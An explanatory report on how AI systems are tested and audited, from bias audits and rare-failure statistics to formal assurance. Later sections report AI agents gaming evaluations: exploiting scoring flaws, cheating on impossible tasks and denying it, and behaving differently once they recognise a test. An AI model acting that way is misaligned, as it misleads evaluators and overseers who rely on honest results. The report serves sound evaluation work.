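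The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX as the sixth company. They have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, so the auditors may start work before the standards they are supposed to check exist. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Discussing the California laws, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations. The accord does not provide one yet, but the six companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

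### Voluntary certification

Organisations can also pay to be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. BSI, the British standards body, is one of the auditors. The standard requires an organisation to define how it will check its AI systems and by what criteria, but does not set the criteria. A bank could earn the certificate whether its limit for wrong answers was 1% or 5%, as long as it had a sound process for choosing the limit and acted on the results.

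Auditors typically revisit certified organisations once a year, which is slow for AI systems that change every month. One scheme calls for new tests every quarter. It comes from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. Quarterly tests limit how long a decline can go unnoticed, but the bank would still need to test each new version before release.

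### New York's bias audits

New York City has the longest record of enforcing a law that requires measured results from AI. Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

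The main result is the *impact ratio*, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women to an interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

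The city sets no pass mark. US federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not require an employer to do anything about a low figure except publish it. It also does not require a margin of error. In the example above, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.51 to 1.10, so the data are consistent with either severe bias against women or a slight preference for them. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, the interval would be about 0.66 to 0.85.

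An employer may also publish ratios from an audit that uses data on other employers' applicants, if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool before. Two companies could then publish the same ratios even if the tool produces quite different results for each company's applicants. Auditors also depend on applicants to state their race and sex, and many leave those questions blank.

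For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit results from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break New York City's Local Law 144, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool meets that test. Someone who finds nothing on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

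The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in the first two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

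Enforcement through complaints depends on people knowing they have grounds to complain. Job applicants usually learn about a hiring tool from the employer's notice, so an employer that breaks the law by giving no notice is the least likely to face a complaint. The department could have searched for missing notices itself, as the students did.

Neither study shows whether the audits made hiring fairer. To find out, researchers would need selection rates from before and after the law took effect, including from employers that published nothing. The better-supported conclusion is that requiring publication produced very little public evidence when employers decided for themselves whether the law applied and the city rarely checked.

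### What Singapore's testers found hard

Singapore tried cooperation instead. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI in fields such as healthcare and finance with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisers wanted to learn how to test real applications, so they did not require anyone to reach a pass mark.

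The first difficulty was deciding what to test. Public benchmarks measure general abilities, but a hospital that summarises medical reports with AI needs to know whether the summaries leave out anything a doctor would act on. Testers had to work this out with people who knew the job, just as the bank had to decide whether an answer that omits the monthly cap is wrong.

Organisations also seldom had a ready set of realistic questions with agreed answers, so testers had to create one, sometimes with the help of a language model. A bank with months of call-centre records is unusual in having real questions to sample. A company launching a new kind of product has none, so its first test can only estimate performance on the questions its staff expect.

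Testers also found that final answers alone often gave them too little information, so they examined the steps that led to those answers. For the fee assistant, this would mean recording the amount the lookup tool returned as well as the reply the customer saw. If the tool returned £15 and the assistant told the customer £12, the fault is in the language model or its instructions. If the tool returned £12, the fault is in the tool or the fee schedule. This testing needs more access than a customer's login provides.

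Most testers used LLM judges, and the pilot's report recommends using them with care and checking their verdicts against human judgements. The participants were volunteers who wanted to learn, and an organisation that feared the result would have had little reason to join, so the pilot probably understates the difficulties of testing.

### Why results are scarce and hard to compare

Many of the rules are too new to have produced anything. The signatories of the White House accord may publish something before the state and EU duties begin, but they have no deadline for doing so.

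Where rules already apply, organisations often have more to lose by publishing than by staying silent. A New York employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.60 gives rejected applicants useful evidence for a lawsuit. If it posts nothing and somebody notices, it risks an initial fine of at most $500. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so the fines can add up, but that matters little without enforcement. Penalties in Illinois are much larger, and its law covers far fewer companies, so failures to publish will be easier to notice. Developers there can still redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, and the redactions may remove the details outsiders need to judge a test.

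Even published results are hard to compare when each organisation chooses what to measure. Suppose 5% of borrowers don't repay their loans. A credit-scoring system that predicts that everybody will repay is right 95% of the time. Another system might catch most of the bad loans but be right only 90% of the time. A buyer who compared the accuracy figures in the two systems' instructions would choose the first, which never identifies a bad loan.

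A common pass mark would solve this only if everyone also used comparable questions, as the Chinese standard shows. Giving every bank the same questions would be difficult, because a test that suits every bank's assistant could not use any one bank's fee schedule. Regulators could more easily standardise the procedure by requiring every bank to draw its questions at random from those its customers ask, use the same definition of a wrong answer, and publish the sample size and confidence bound. Readers could then compare how often two banks' assistants tell customers the wrong fee, even if one bank has a limit of 1% and the other 2%.

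## What can a passed test not show?

The bank's March test supports the claim that the assistant gives wrong answers no more than 1% of the time on the kinds of fee questions customers asked last winter. It is much weaker evidence about failures too rare to turn up in 628 answers, or about questions customers have started asking since. It cannot support broader claims, such as that the assistant is trustworthy. A system may also pass for reasons that have little to do with how it will behave in use.

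### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose the bank also wants the assistant almost never to reveal one customer's account details to another, and sets a limit of one conversation in a million. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent conversations without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

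The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. With no leak in 628 conversations, the bound is 3/628, or about 0.5%. To lower the bound to one in a million, the bank needs about three million conversations without a leak, or about 4.7 million if there is one leak. Checking three million conversations at two minutes each would take one person more than fifty years.

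A small test is also very unlikely to expose a bad system. If the assistant leaked details in one conversation in 100,000, ten times the limit, a test of 628 conversations would have about a 0.6% chance of catching a leak.

Aircraft engineers face a more extreme version of this problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit would fail about once every ten billion hours. A tester would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one copy fail, or 114 years if 10,000 copies ran at once.

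Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because each successive bug appears less often.

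Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by considering what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion and the software runs for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To conclude from the same test that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, the observer must have been almost that confident before the test.

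Littlewood and Strigini point out that a backup program does not fail independently of the main one, because an input that defeats one is probably difficult and so more likely to defeat the other. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs can therefore be expected to fail together more often than once in a million, which would be the rate if their failures were independent. The same applies if the bank has a second language model check every reply for leaks.

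### Prior evidence and operating experience

These arguments apply to testing alone, and the bank has other evidence. If the bank's database releases only the records of the customer who has logged in, the assistant cannot leak anybody else's, whatever it writes. The bank can inspect the database's access controls, which are conventional software and much simpler than a language model. Inspecting them can support the kind of well-founded prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini say an observer needs.

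A good track record is weaker evidence. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an observer who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all n attempts should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next attempt fails is still one in twelve.

Operating experience can supply the large sample that a test lacks. A large bank's assistant might handle three million conversations in a year or two, whereas no airline could collect ten billion flying hours before the first flight. But the bank would need to be confident of hearing about every leak, and a major update to the assistant would make the earlier experience less relevant. Past performance can also mislead. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell telephone switches in the US, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

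In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made far longer tests feasible, but the testing software, or whatever decides if an output is correct, could still be wrong. The bank could generate three million artificial conversations and have software search them for leaks, but software that could not recognise a leaked address would miss that kind of leak however many conversations it searched.

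*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, although it also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini mention the option of setting less demanding requirements for some systems, at least early in their working life. The decision would then depend on what risk society accepts, rather than on claiming more than the technical evidence supports. The bank could similarly accept a looser limit while only 10,000 customers have the assistant.

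### Forecasting from the worst questions

Rare failures leave traces before they happen. A question that got a safe answer today may have had a one-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these hidden chances to predict failures in a much larger set of questions:

1. For each test question, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer. They can do this by asking many times or, more cheaply, from the probabilities the model assigns to words.
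2. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
3. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such questions are.
4. They extend the line to the number of questions expected in use.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line then predicts a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst question in 10,000, and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. Repeated trials add little to an estimate of the average error rate, but they are useful here because the aim is to find out how risky each question is.

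Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk in 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, their forecasts for the single worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

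A factor of ten is a large error for a compliance decision. If the bank's forecast were one leak in two million conversations, the true rate could easily be five times the limit. The method also depends heavily on which ten questions score highest. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, and always drew both sets from the same source. The forecasts are therefore better suited to deciding what to fix before release than to showing that a system meets a limit.

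Newer methods estimate how likely rare failures are for a given question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful ones are common, and then reweights them to match the original model. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by treating a rare event as a chain of more common ones. For example, three steps with a chance of one in 100 each give a combined probability of one in a million. The paper warns that an earlier method often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures and so estimates their probability as zero. An auditor who sees an estimate of zero should therefore check whether the method could have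 produced a different result.

### When customers ask something else

One of the two wrong answers in March gave last year's fee for foreign cash. Suppose it was the only question about foreign cash in the sample, and the assistant always gets that fee wrong. In winter, when few people travel, the observed error rate is 0.32%. If foreign cash makes up 2% of questions in July, the expected error rate is about 2.2%, more than twice the limit, although the assistant hasn't changed. The March bound of 0.999% is still valid for winter questions, but it doesn't apply to the mix of questions customers ask in July.

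The bank could guard against changes in how often customers ask about each fee by showing that the assistant meets the limit on each of its 48 fees separately. To be 95% confident of all 48 results at once, it would need 684 error-free answers for each fee, or 32,832 in total. Marking them would take about 1,100 hours, and the result would hold only if customers kept asking about each fee in much the same way. Drawing a new sample every few months would take less work, as would checking the fee schedule in a conventional program.

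New users and new uses are harder to allow for, because the bank does not know what people will ask. If it opens the assistant to small businesses, their questions may involve several accounts and much larger sums. Existing customers may start asking which account they should close to save money. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability means its reliability in a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to predict it from tests in a different environment. The bank can at least record which users and uses the result covers, so that a manager who wants to extend the assistant to businesses can see that the March test did not include any.

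### Attackers and long tasks

Attackers choose their messages deliberately and can repeat them. If a message has a one-in-1,000 chance of making the assistant reveal account details, then by the rule of three, an attacker who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting repeated messages would therefore reduce this risk, whereas a better average score might not.

To find new attacks, the bank needs people who try to break the assistant. As one way to assess security, CAISI describes competitions in which participants develop new attacks. A test made up of known attacks can show that the bank has fixed old weaknesses, but attackers will have read about those attacks too and may try others.

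A small risk of failure at each step adds up over a long task. Suppose the bank turns the assistant into an agent that investigates complaints and issues refunds. If each step has an independent chance p of an error that makes the whole task fail, the chance that a task of n steps fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula Butler and Finelli use for flight software. With a failure rate of 0.1% per step, the agent would fail about 5% of 50-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks.

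Real agents do not fit the formula exactly. They sometimes notice and correct a mistake, but one mistake can cause several more, and the error rate may rise as a task goes on. Butler and Finelli note that a failure rate that changes over time needs even more testing, because the tester has to estimate it at each stage. The bank should therefore test the agent on whole tasks as long as the real ones, rather than test single steps and multiply the results.

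### Does the test measure the right thing?

*Construct validity* is whether a test measures the property it is said to measure. The bank's fee test has fairly good construct validity, since its items are real customer questions and its answer key is the fee schedule. But the bank's broader rule is that customers must get accurate fee information, and an answer can state the right amount so confusingly that customers misread it. To check for this, the bank could show 100 customers the assistant's answers and ask what they would expect to pay.

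Published benchmarks often have to measure something much vaguer, such as reasoning or safety. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmarks do this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, dated from 2018 to 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. A language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each. The table gives some of their findings.

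| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Takes all its items from readily available data | 12.3% |
| Picks at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Gives evidence of its own construct validity | 53.4% |

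Almost half of the benchmarks with a definition defined something whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. Two developers could both report that their models are harmless and mean different things.

Convenient data can make a test narrower than people realise. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger ones. Format requirements can also make a score understate what a model knows. About a fifth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a set structure, and a model that knows the answer but gets the structure wrong loses the mark.

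The review covers academic papers, so it provides little evidence about the private tests that companies run on their own products. Its judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Small differences between the percentages may therefore not be reliable, but this subjectivity could hardly explain the finding that so few papers used any statistics.

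Agent benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular ones. Seven had flaws in how they decided whether an agent had succeeded, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill, or could not pass even if it had that skill. On the airline benchmark described earlier, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time. It passed them because some requests were impossible and the scoring counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

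An easy way to check any test is to run it on a deliberately useless system. The bank could score an assistant that always quotes the most common fee. If that assistant scores well, the test has a gap.

Psychologists also ask whether a test agrees with other tests of the same thing (*convergent validity*) and differs from tests of other things (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks. For the bank, it is probably most useful to compare test results with complaints. If versions that score better do not lead to fewer complaints about wrong fees, the test may be measuring the wrong thing.

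### Leaked questions and chosen results

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, looked for signs of leaked test questions in four openly available *base models*, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers, although none of that text was in the prompt.

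ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, along with their official solutions. In one case it copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Marking every leaked item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

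The adjusted scores are not estimates of true ability. Marking all the leaked problems wrong is too harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of them without having seen them. But the researchers counted only complete copies, and a model can also benefit from seeing a paraphrase. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also finds that similar scores from different models can differ substantially in how trustworthy they are.

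Changing the questions gives another kind of evidence. On 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, solved 83.8% of the originals but 68.0% of versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks might be harder, but that would make it hard to explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included grading rules that did not appear in its instructions in 9 of 63 tasks from another benchmark. An LLM judge identified these cases, so the count may be slightly off. The previous version of Kimi did this in one task.

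The bank's own test is fairly safe from leaks because it uses recent customer questions. The benchmark scores in its supplier's brochure are not.

Those scores may also be only the favourable ones. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and each scores higher on ten. If one developer publishes only the ten on which its model scored higher, readers will think that model is clearly better, although every published score is correct. Even a careful auditor cannot detect this from the published results. The bank could ask its supplier for a list of every test it ran, and whether the supplier wrote that list before seeing the scores.

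### Exploited scoring

Agents can also score well by finding the answer somewhere they should not look, or by satisfying the scoring software without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the logs of CAISI's past tests for both kinds of cheating. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of logs on two public benchmarks, and in at least 4.8% on an internal security test.

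They count a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the test, whether or not the agent broke a rule it knew about. This makes sense for a test record because the bank wants to know whether the result is valid and doesn't need to settle what the agent intended.

Other researchers have found much higher rates. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,385 agent runs on 15 benchmarks, and on one benchmark found evidence of exploited flaws in 67% of runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents scored between 0.45 and 1.00 higher by using a flaw than by doing the task as intended. The rates probably vary so much because some benchmarks are easier to exploit than others, so a low rate on one is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

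Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models in a UK government study cheated on security tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. An agent's own account of how it solved a task is therefore poor audit evidence.

Evaluators can find many of these flaws first. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes software that attacks a benchmark's scoring and then helps to repair it. The software found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on most of them without solving any tasks. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%. NIST describes another method, in which evaluators include tasks that nobody could solve honestly, so that any pass reveals a shortcut. In research on this method, some leading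 models cheated on most of the impossible tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

### When a system recognises the test

A test predicts how a system will behave in use only if the system behaves the same way when tested. Models can often tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it studied represent the two differently internally. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as US models.

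A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared models' compliance with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they did not. The difference exceeded 1% in only five of 25 models.

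Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

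Developers publish more about whether models recognise tests than about how that recognition changes the models' behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that recognising a test had influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The company gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse the model behaved as a result. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit's other findings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

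For the fee assistant this is a minor worry. Its test uses real customers' questions, which look the same as live ones, and there is no obvious reason why a model would quote the right overdraft charge in testing and the wrong one to customers. The worry matters much more if the bank wants to show that an agent with access to customers' money never misuses that money.

### Checking the reason for a pass

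The bank could add these entries to its test record for an agent:

| Possible reason for an undeserved pass | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Leaked items | When the team wrote or collected each item, and who had access to it before the test |
| Selective reporting | Every test the team planned or ran on this version, including those it left out of the summary |
| Exploited scoring | How many transcripts someone checked for shortcuts, how they chose them, and the score with and without the suspect runs |
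| Recognition of the test | How the test differed from real use, the share of transcripts with signs of recognition, and the results for those transcripts separately |

Withholding test items is the simplest remedy for leaks, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private. This does not stop an agent from exploiting the scoring or recognising that it is being tested.

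Realistic settings make it harder for a model to recognise a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software builders to give models realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. Dubois and colleagues mention one small giveaway, a file path containing the word "benchmark" in the error messages of a safety test for agents. In another experiment, researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users, but a bank that rents its model cannot do this because it lacks access to the model's internals.

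Reading transcripts can reveal both shortcuts and signs that a model recognised the test, but CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour. If an agent cheats in 0.3% of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has a 14% chance of seeing an example. By the rule of three, the reviewer would need to read about 1,000 for a 95% chance. Reviewers can improve their odds by choosing which transcripts to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest runs that only just passed, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

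Comparing the test with live use is a more direct check, since it does not depend on anyone guessing what went wrong. Suppose the bank marks 1,600 live answers in the month after launch and finds 24 wrong, or 1.5%, compared with two in 628 in the test. If the true error rate were the same in both, there would be only about a 1% chance that two or fewer of the 26 errors fell in the test. The test and live use therefore probably differ in some way, and the bank can narrow down the cause by running the 1,600 live questions through the test set-up. If the assistant makes about as many mistakes there, customers are probably asking harder questions than they did in winter. If it gets nearly all of them right, the test set-up itself differs from live use in a way that matters, and the bank should not rely on any test result until it knows why.

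## How does a test record differ from formal assurance?

A supervisor or business customer may read the bank's test record and still ask for "formal assurance". The phrase can mean a professional opinion, a certificate, a structured argument or a mathematical proof. These rest on different evidence, and different people are responsible if they are wrong. The bank is responsible for its own test record, which supports a narrow claim about how one version of the assistant handled the fee questions customers asked last winter.

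### An independent professional's opinion

In an *assurance engagement*, an independent practitioner, usually from an accounting firm, gathers evidence about a claim and gives a written conclusion that others can rely on. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for claims about anything other than past financial results. In the bank's case, the claim would be that the assistant met the 1% criterion in the March test.

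In a *reasonable assurance* engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a positive conclusion, such as "in our opinion, the bank's statement is correct in all material respects". A *limited assurance* engagement involves less work and leaves a greater risk of a wrong conclusion. The practitioner concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest the statement was materially wrong, and must warn readers that this is substantially less assurance. US accountants call the first an examination and the second a review, as Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* explains.

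For limited assurance on the March test, a practitioner might interview the test team, check the arithmetic and re-mark 50 answers. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would probably re-mark all 628 and check what stops the team from altering transcripts.

Neither level is a percentage, and IAASB notes that practitioners cannot ordinarily quantify the assurance they obtain. The bank's 95% confidence bound accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. A practitioner must also consider whether the bank's statement could be wrong for other reasons, whether the bank's own controls would catch the mistake, and whether the audit would catch it if they did not. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners check samples and rely on judgement.

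The practitioner may accept the work only if the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "Customers get accurate fee information" is too vague, but the 1% limit with its definitions would probably meet these requirements. If the bank had lost 60 of the transcripts, the practitioner might give a conclusion "except for" the missing evidence, decline to give a conclusion, or withdraw from the engagement.

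Practitioners must be independent in mind and in appearance. A firm that helped design the bank's test would be reviewing its own work. One partner takes responsibility for the engagement, and bringing in a machine learning expert does not reduce it. Who can sue over a wrong conclusion depends on national law and the contract. In the English case *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to investors who relied on the accounts when buying shares. A customer who paid an unexpected fee would likewise have a better claim against the bank than against its auditor.

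The test record gives the practitioner most of the evidence. For one narrow use, the bank's test plan also sets two things that ISAE 3000 leaves open: the criteria for judging the system's behaviour and the number of outputs to sample. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that the AI field should adopt ISAE 3000 and focus on developing criteria for AI. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells audits and would benefit. But the argument draws on experience with EU audits of large online platforms, where auditors could check whether a platform had followed its procedures but had few criteria for judging how its algorithms behaved. Brown also points out that nobody has settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample.

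Practitioners have no duty to carry out further checks after the date of their report, so an opinion on the March test would not cover later changes.

### A report of agreed procedures

The bank could spend less by commissioning a report of *agreed-upon procedures*. The bank and an accountant agree on a list of checks, then the accountant carries them out and reports the facts. The accountant might report re-marking 150 randomly chosen answers and agreeing with the bank on all of them. The accountant would give no opinion on whether the assistant met the limit, so readers would have to draw their own conclusions.

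*ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the IAASB's standard for this work, does not class it as an assurance engagement and does not always require the accountant to be independent. The bank must confirm that the checks suit their purpose, and the accountant must refuse the work if they clearly do not. But the accountant need not look for discarded runs unless that is one of the listed checks.

Buyers could easily mistake a report on agreed procedures for an assurance opinion. *AI Accuracy*, a page from the US accounting firm Sensiba, advertises agreed procedures that include recalculating a model's accuracy on a sample. It says this work differs from an opinion, but also promotes it under the heading of "independent assurance". In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, an executive at an auditing software company prefers the term "evaluation report", because "assurance" is a regulated term in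 many places.

### Certificates and accreditation

A *certificate* is a statement by an independent body that an organisation, product or process meets published requirements. Certifiers, like laboratories, can seek *accreditation*, in which a body such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service checks their competence and impartiality for a particular kind of work. Some certifiers have no accreditation, and one accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI, so a buyer should check whether a certifier is accredited, and for what.

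An assurance provider's independence also needs checking. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK AI assurance market, but third-party firms were a relatively small part of it.

Auditors who certify a *management system* examine how an organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. They might use the March test record as evidence that the bank tests its AI as its policy requires. If the assistant had failed, the bank could still have earned the certificate by keeping the assistant offline. A certifier of a *product* compares the product itself with a requirement, such as the 1% limit. The certificate should identify the product's version. In both cases, the certifier is responsible for its decision, and the bank remains responsible for what the assistant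 tells customers.

The accounting firm KPMG has a certificate for its AI management system and another for an AI agent that interviews staff to record their expertise. KPMG (2026) reports that the agent underwent more than 900 technical tests covering several risks, including false statements and attacks through malicious instructions. That many tests would give limited evidence about each risk. If 900 random tests were divided equally among five kinds of failure and none failed, the upper bound on the rate of each kind would be about 1.7%. CFO Dive quotes KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli as saying that the certification is evidence of rigour but does not eliminate risks.

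A certifier may also want evidence that a test record does not contain. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI, published criteria in 2021 that require a report on remaining risks at least every quarter. The report covers test results as well as security, changes to the system and reported harm. If an industry has no accepted standard for accuracy, the organisation must record that as a risk.

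Some products use the terms of both opinions and certificates. One example is the joint AICPA and AIUC scheme reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). A buyer should find out whether such a scheme produces a practitioner's opinion, a certifier's decision or both, and which version of the system it covers.

### Assurance levels for leading AI developers

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after seeing very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels to show this difference in audits of companies that develop the most capable AI. The levels apply to the safety and security of the whole company, including systems it uses only internally.

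| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the models' internals, logs and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
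| 3: high | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

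In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was immediately achievable. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027 if developers and funders invested soon. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They also want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, much as the bank's release gate rejects an old test record.

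Detailed test records matter most at level 2 and above, where auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests. Records alone cannot support a claim about the whole company, because they would not reveal a model that the company never mentioned.

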